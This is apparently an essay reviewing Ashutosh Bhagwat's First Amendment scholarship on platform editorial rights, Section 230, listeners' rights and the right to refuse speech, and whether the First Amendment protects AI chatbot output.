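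Because the Court did not say how far editorial rights extend, Bhagwat proposes his own limits. He would give the strongest protection to a platform's right to carry legal speech that government dislikes, since a ban also silences the user. He would give weaker protection to the right to refuse speech that government wants carried, provided the platform can say who required it. Under his proposal, government could make platforms show the opening hours of polling places or the location of storm shelters, but not messages that encourage voting or discourage smoking. He would let government require more of platforms than of newspapers because platforms mostly carry other people's posts and do not run out of space.

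### Why platforms should not judge truth

Editorial rights also conflict with many progressive proposals. Hate speech and most lies are legal in the United States, so the government cannot order platforms to remove them. In 2021 Senator Amy Klobuchar proposed to withdraw Section 230's protection from health misinformation that platforms' algorithms promote. Bhagwat thinks this would probably be unconstitutional too, because it singles out legal speech by its content. Critics can still press platforms to remove more of this speech voluntarily, but he thinks platforms should not take on that job.

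*The New Gatekeepers?* (2024) contains an earlier version of his argument, which begins with the newspapers and broadcasters that once decided what most Americans heard. Three television networks dominated national news, and each wanted the largest possible audience, so they avoided taking sides. A 1972 poll named the CBS newsreader Walter Cronkite the most trusted man in America. Bhagwat accepts that Cronkite earned this trust but thinks it also depended on the public having few other voices to compare him with.

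Platforms do not face the scarcity or have the motive that made the networks gatekeepers. They can carry almost unlimited material, and they earn money by showing people what interests them, true or not. Their engineers also have no training in journalism, science or history. Some facts are simple, such as that vaccines do not cause autism, but many disputes depend on judgment. Bhagwat's example is whether schools needed to close for so long during the pandemic, a question on which parents and teachers may reasonably disagree.

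He also objects on principle, citing Brandeis's view that the remedy for false speech is more speech. But he admits in the same chapter that open debate has not produced agreement on whom to trust, and that the lack of agreed facts has led to deeply irrational policies. So more speech has not worked as a remedy yet. His practical objection is stronger, because even someone who wants a gatekeeper has reason not to choose Facebook.

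### Section 230 and the rules Bhagwat accepts

Bhagwat opposes repealing Section 230 because platforms that could be sued over any post would either stop carrying users' posts or delete whatever looked risky. He cites two existing exceptions to the law's protection as evidence. Platforms that receive copyright complaints often remove lawful material because that is safest. When Congress removed protection for sex trafficking in 2018, platforms responded by banning almost anything connected with sex work. This cut consensual sex workers off from safer ways to find clients and share information and, as far as he can see, had no significant effect on trafficking.

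The Ash Center's *Sunset and Renew* supports a 2024 draft bill to let Section 230 expire, but only if Congress also updates the law. Farid Johnson (2026), policy director of the Knight First Amendment Institute, sides with Bhagwat against repeal and prefers targeted reforms.

Courts may narrow Section 230 before Congress does. In August 2024 a federal appeals court let a mother sue TikTok after its algorithm recommended a "Blackout Challenge" video to her ten-year-old daughter, who died attempting the challenge. Relying on *Moody*, the judges reasoned that if recommendations are the platform's own expression, Section 230 does not cover them, because it protects platforms only from liability for other people's speech. Other courts disagree, and Bhagwat treats the question as unsettled. Still, the case shows a difficulty with his position, because the more a platform resembles an editor, the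 harder it is to explain why it should not be liable as one.

In the last chapter, Bhagwat applies the medical rule "first, do no harm" to regulation. He would presume against new laws aimed at social media because officials have a motive to suppress criticism, and because the industry changes too fast for them to predict its harms. He does not extend this presumption to older, general laws. He wants antitrust regulators to look harder at the big platforms, and welcomes the lawsuit the Federal Trade Commission filed in 2020 over Facebook's purchases of Instagram and WhatsApp. A judge ruled for the company in November 2025. He would also have courts hold platforms to their own terms of service, since users provide their data and attention in exchange, and allow suits over dangerous design features. He is interested in a proposal for a registry where parents could keep their children off social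 media or set a curfew, though he doubts that parents should have full control over children above 16.

Bhagwat also accepts a few new laws. The legal scholar Danielle Citron counted 9,500 websites in 2020 that specialised in harmful material, mainly intimate images posted without consent. She proposes to remove Section 230's protection from sites that deliberately solicit such images, stalking or harassment, or deliberately keep them online. Bhagwat supports this but is wary of including sites that merely had "reason to believe" the material was abusive, since that standard could encourage needless removals. He also wants a federal privacy law that would make companies secure personal data, tell people how they use it, and let people see and correct it. He would give people the right to stop the sale of only sensitive data, such as medical records. He distrusts broad rights of deletion because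 a future political candidate could use them to erase records of past misconduct.

Finally, he would let Congress require platforms to offer users an internal appeal when they remove a post or close an account. He would not demand detailed explanations, given that YouTube reported removing more than a billion comments in three months of 2020.

### The problem of scale

The legal scholar Kyle Langvardt uses the same kind of number to argue against strong editorial rights. In *Can the First Amendment Scale?*, he says that leaving editors alone promotes free speech at a newspaper but threatens it at a company that handles millions of other people's posts a day. *Moody v. NetChoice* (2025), a post on the law blog Balkinization, makes the related point that both states and platform owners now govern what users say, while traditional First Amendment law deals only with government and citizen.

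Bhagwat replies that users who lose access to one platform can go to another, whereas no one can avoid the state. In 2024 Brazil's supreme court blocked X nationwide, which no company could do to a rival. He is right that governments have more power, but changing platforms is harder than he suggests. Trump could start Truth Social and bring an audience with him, but a small shop that loses its Facebook page loses the customers who followed it there. Bhagwat concedes elsewhere in the book that many small businesses depend on social media, and that four companies together may be able to shape public debate as the three networks once did.

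Langvardt's objection does not justify the Florida and Texas laws. The Regulatory Review's *A New Approach to Understanding Content Moderation* (2025) summarises an article in which Langvardt and Alan Rozenshtein warn that badly designed rules can make platforms worse, and cite those two laws as examples. The objection supports narrower limits on platforms' power over users, such as Bhagwat's internal appeal. An appeal would help a user whom Facebook banned by mistake, but not one it banned intentionally.

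## Speakers, listeners and AI-generated speech

In *Respecting Listeners' Autonomy* (2025), written for a law review symposium at the University of Southern California, Bhagwat shifts his focus from the companies that carry speech to the people who receive it, and asks whether the First Amendment protects a person who does not want to listen. He bases his answer on the idea that speech requires both a speaker and a listener. This idea matters for AI output (the text, images or sound that a generative AI system produces in response to a user) because it is unclear who, if anyone, is speaking when a chatbot answers.

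### The right to hear

Listeners' rights are an audience's First Amendment interest in receiving speech. Bhagwat traces them to *Lamont v. Postmaster General* (1965). A federal law required the Post Office to hold mail it judged to be "communist political propaganda" and deliver it only if the addressee asked in writing. The Supreme Court unanimously struck down the law, the first federal statute it had held to violate the First Amendment. Foreigners almost certainly have no First Amendment right to mail propaganda into the United States, so the Court relied on the rights of the Americans who would receive it.

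In the second main case, *Virginia Pharmacy* (1976), consumers challenged a Virginia law that barred pharmacists from advertising prescription drug prices. No pharmacist joined them, so the Court could decide the case only if the consumers had their own right to receive the information. It held that they did, though it added that the right exists "where a speaker exists".

Bhagwat doubts that the Court had good evidence of a willing speaker. Pharmacists could avoid competing on price as long as none of them advertised. He accepts that some would probably advertise once the ban ended, but thinks it far from clear that this would help any particular consumer in the case. His doubt is reasonable, but the ban itself made it hard to know who wanted to advertise. If courts required evidence of a willing speaker before hearing from listeners, the government could defend a ban by citing a lack of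 willing speakers that the ban itself had caused.

*Red Lion* (1969) is a better example of what can go wrong. The Court upheld a rule that broadcasters who aired a personal attack must give the target time to reply, and said that the rights of viewers and listeners came first. But a station could avoid the duty by staying away from controversy, so a rule meant to help audiences may have left them with less to hear. When the Federal Communications Commission repealed the broader policy in 1987, it concluded that stations had a strong incentive to avoid controversial subjects.

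Bhagwat criticizes courts for treating speakers and listeners separately, because he argues that expression is "a joint activity". He points out that the First Amendment protects "the freedom of speech", not a right to speak or a right to listen. This continues his 2011 argument that speech is valuable largely because it helps people form groups.

A speaker must also be free to choose an audience. A law that barred the 2024 presidential candidates from advertising in Pennsylvania, a swing state, would violate that freedom even if it let them advertise in California and Texas. UC Davis School of Law lists a forthcoming article by Bhagwat and Enrique Armijo called *The Right to an Audience*.

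### Refusing to listen

The Supreme Court has long held that government may not force people to speak. In 1943, for instance, it ruled that public schools could not make the children of Jehovah's Witnesses salute the flag. Bhagwat thinks people must have a matching right to refuse to listen to the government's messages, at least on politics, art and culture. If the party in power could make voters sit through its propaganda but not its opponents', the next election would not be fair. He accepts that the right has limits, since airline passengers have to hear the safety announcement and employees have to attend training on sexual harassment.

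Private speakers are a harder case. Under the state action doctrine, nobody has a constitutional right to be left alone by a street preacher, so Bhagwat asks whether government may step in to help the unwilling listener. The Court has mostly suggested that it may not. In *Cohen v. California* (1971), it said that people in a courthouse who were offended by the vulgar anti-draft slogan on a man's jacket could look away. In *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011), it threw out a father's damages award against a church that had picketed his son's military funeral.

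The main exception is the home. The Court has let people refuse further mail from a particular sender, and has upheld a ban on picketing aimed at a single house. Bhagwat thinks the number of listeners matters more than the place. He uses Eugene Volokh's terms to distinguish "one-to-many" speech, such as a protest or a social media post, from "one-to-one" speech addressed to a particular person. He argues that one listener's objection should never silence a protest, because others may want to hear it. He therefore thinks *Snyder* was right, as the church was addressing the public. But if a person has clearly told a speaker to stop talking to them, Bhagwat would let government punish the speaker for continuing.

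Bhagwat thinks an objection to unwanted speech has to come from the listener. He thinks the Court was wrong in *Hill v. Colorado* (2000) to uphold a law that, near health care facilities, barred people from coming within eight feet of anyone without consent in order to protest, educate or counsel, because the state had decided in advance which speech patients would not want. He would also have each objection expire, perhaps after an hour or two in person and after weeks or months online, so that people have a chance to change their minds.

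The proposal would change how courts analyze cases such as *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), in which a man kept sending Facebook messages to a local musician he had never met, even though she repeatedly blocked him. The Court treated this as a case about threats and held that the state had to prove he had at least recklessly disregarded the risk of frightening her. Bhagwat thinks this was the wrong inquiry. She had made clear that the messages were unwanted, so in his view a properly drafted law could have punished him even if every message had been innocuous. The same reasoning supports the federal Do Not Call list and laws against spam.

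His argument is less convincing when applied to abortion clinics. Bhagwat says that people who keep addressing an unwilling listener often want to hurt, not to persuade. That may describe some protesters, but the counsellors who won *McCullen v. Coakley* (2014), which struck down 35-foot buffer zones around Massachusetts clinics, hoped to change patients' minds through quiet conversation. Under Bhagwat's rule, they could still approach each patient once. That may be a fair compromise, but its justification would have to be that the patient's wishes outweigh the counsellor's, not that the counsellor's speech is worthless.

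Bhagwat credits Erin Miller, a law professor who helped organise the symposium, with the objection that people who can refuse speech will encounter fewer ideas they dislike. She cautions against making the listener's choice the model for free speech in general. A speaker in a public park tries to reach people who did not ask to listen, and some of them may learn something. Bhagwat answers that his rule does not apply to one-to-many speech, so even the most irritable people will still encounter views they reject.

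That answer works for stalkers and telemarketers, but Bhagwat also favours a change that would affect one-to-many speech. He likes a proposal from a Stanford group led by the political scientist Francis Fukuyama to make platforms let users choose the "middleware", the software that filters and ranks posts. This would give listeners more control than the Florida and Texas laws, under which legislators decide what users should see. But a user could choose software that hides every post from the other political party, which would worsen the siloing that worried Bhagwat in *Our Democratic First Amendment*.

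### When words are not speech

The 2025 article assumes that there is speech to refuse. In *When Speech Is Not “Speech”* (2017), Bhagwat had asked which uses of language the First Amendment covers at all. He thought the Supreme Court had created a problem by treating nearly all sharing of information as speech, refusing in 2010 to recognise new categories of unprotected speech without a historical basis, and applying strict scrutiny in 2015 to any law that is content-based on its face. Together, these decisions suggest that a law against selling people's shopping records is presumptively unconstitutional, because it restricts the communication of certain facts.

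Bhagwat bases his test on self-government theory. He argues that the First Amendment should protect collective, communicative activity relevant to democratic citizenship, and he reads "relevant" broadly enough to include science, religion, culture and private conversation. An inaccurate navigation chart fails the test because its purpose is purely practical, even though it communicates facts. A sailor who runs aground can therefore sue the publisher without raising a free speech problem. Courts already allow such claims, and Bhagwat offers a reason why they should.

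The test also excludes private diaries and talking to oneself, because neither has an audience. The philosopher Seana Shiffrin finds it "highly intuitive" that free speech covers diaries. Bhagwat replies that other parts of the Constitution can protect them, such as the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches.

In a 2015 article, Bhagwat examines laws that restrict the production of speech, such as bans on recording public officials in public places. He argues that the First Amendment should protect this activity because a right to publish a recording means little if nobody may make one, and because the press clause supports protecting it. He would protect it less than communication itself, since producing speech can cause separate harms. In 2017 he applied the idea to a diary whose author is preparing an article for the public. In his view, the diary is still not speech, but it may deserve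 some protection as a step toward speech.

Bhagwat admits that it can be difficult to decide what is relevant to citizenship. He thinks ordinary malpractice law raises no First Amendment problem, even though a doctor's bad advice consists of words. A harder case is a former Florida law that barred doctors from asking most patients whether they owned guns, because whether guns are a medical matter is a political question. He would require substantial evidence of harm in such cases. Because judges would make these decisions, his test gives them much of the discretion that he would deny to legislators.

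The 2017 article also makes editorial rights depend on their value to democracy. Bhagwat argued that broadband companies have no First Amendment right to block or slow down websites, partly because they wanted to do so for technical and financial reasons rather than ideological ones. This argument is in tension with his later defence of platforms, which answers charges of political bias by pointing to the platforms' interest in profit. The two positions can still be reconciled, because platforms have long removed posts because of their content, whereas Bhagwat found no history of broadband companies discriminating on ideological grounds.

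### Who speaks when a chatbot answers

Bhagwat's 2025 article does not mention AI, and UC Davis School of Law's list of his publications has no title about it, so these sources give no basis for attributing a view on AI output to him. But his work is directly relevant to a common argument for protecting that output.

Barthold (2026), in *AI + 1A*, a paper from the advocacy group TechFreedom, bases this argument on the right to receive information. The paper argues that Americans may encounter ideas from any source and judge them for themselves, so it does not matter whether a person wrote the words. *Should the First Amendment Protect Generative AI Outputs*, from the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, adds that courts have never required a human author. It cites *Brown*, the violent video games case, where the Court protected speech that arises when a player interacts with the game's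 characters.

Peter Salib takes the opposite view in *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech* (2024). He argues that no one with First Amendment rights is speaking when an AI system produces output, so the output is not protected speech. He also warns that full protection could block the safety rules that federal lawmakers have proposed for advanced AI.

Courts have barely begun to address the question. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a mother sued a chatbot company after her fourteen-year-old son, who had talked with its chatbots for months, killed himself. In May 2025 a federal judge in Florida declined, at that early stage, to hold that the chatbots' output was speech, but let the company invoke its users' First Amendment rights. The parties agreed to settle in January 2026. If Bhagwat is right that expression is a joint activity, a court could not for long separate whether the output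 is speech from whether users have a right to receive it, because that right depends on the output being speech.

*Lamont* is the strongest precedent for Barthold's side, since the Court protected the audience of foreign propagandists who had no First Amendment rights. But those propagandists were people trying to communicate, so the case does not show that the First Amendment protects listeners when there is no speaker. *Brown* has a similar limit, because in 2011 people wrote the lines that video game characters spoke.

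Bhagwat's defence of editorial rights could support protection for AI-generated speech if the developer is the speaker, though he has not said so himself. Barthold argues that AI companies make expressive choices when they select training data, decide what behaviour to train for and build guardrails. A company that trains its chatbot not to praise terrorism makes a choice much like Facebook's when it removes such praise. Neither company has read most of the text it delivers, but a person usually wrote each Facebook post and meant something by it.

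The user is often a better candidate for the speaker. According to *AI Outputs Are Not Protected Speech*, Sunstein thinks the output of today's systems is best understood as their users' protected speech. Someone who has a chatbot draft a leaflet about a school board election and then hands it out is plainly speaking to an audience. Bhagwat's argument about producing speech would cover the drafting. In 2017 he suggested that the press clause might protect the use of a computer as a tool for mass communication, and that reasoning extends easily to a chatbot.

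One could also infer from his account an argument against protection. Suppose a person, alone, asks a chatbot a question and reads the answer. The developer did not choose the answer, and the user did not know what it would be. If neither is the speaker, the joint activity lacks one of its parties. The exchange looks more like talking to oneself, which Bhagwat places outside the free speech clause. The Court's remark in *Virginia Pharmacy* that listeners have a right "where a speaker exists" would support the same conclusion.

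AI agents that act with little supervision make the question harder. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Of Slop and Swarms* imagines a man named Thaler who tells an AI system to "take down all politicians who want to regulate AI". The system picks the targets, writes the posts, makes the images and decides where to publish them. The posts have an audience and a political message, but no person chose any of the words. Thaler resembles a donor who pays consultants to defeat a candidate, except that the consultants would be speakers too. On Bhagwat's account, a court would have to decide whether wanting a political result is enough to make Thaler the speaker.

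Some disputes about AI may not depend on who is speaking. A chatbot that gives the wrong dose of a drug resembles the inaccurate navigation chart, and under Bhagwat's 2017 test the patient could probably sue regardless of who counted as the speaker. Under his 2025 argument, the government could penalise a company whose AI companion app kept messaging a user who had told it to stop. That argument would offer less protection against a campaign that used AI to write a separate message to each of a million voters, because each voter could stop further messages only after receiving the first.

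*The Myth of Rights* suggests a way to protect AI output without identifying a speaker. If a state barred chatbots from criticising its governor, the structural objection would be that people should not trust officials with that power, whoever was speaking. This too is an inference, but Bhagwat wrote in 2017 that government control over citizens' knowledge, culture and values is inconsistent with popular sovereignty. The structural view is a better basis for protection than a search for a hidden speaker, and it partly answers Salib's worry about safety rules. A law requiring developers to test whether a model could help someone build a weapon would give officials much less power over what citizens think of them.
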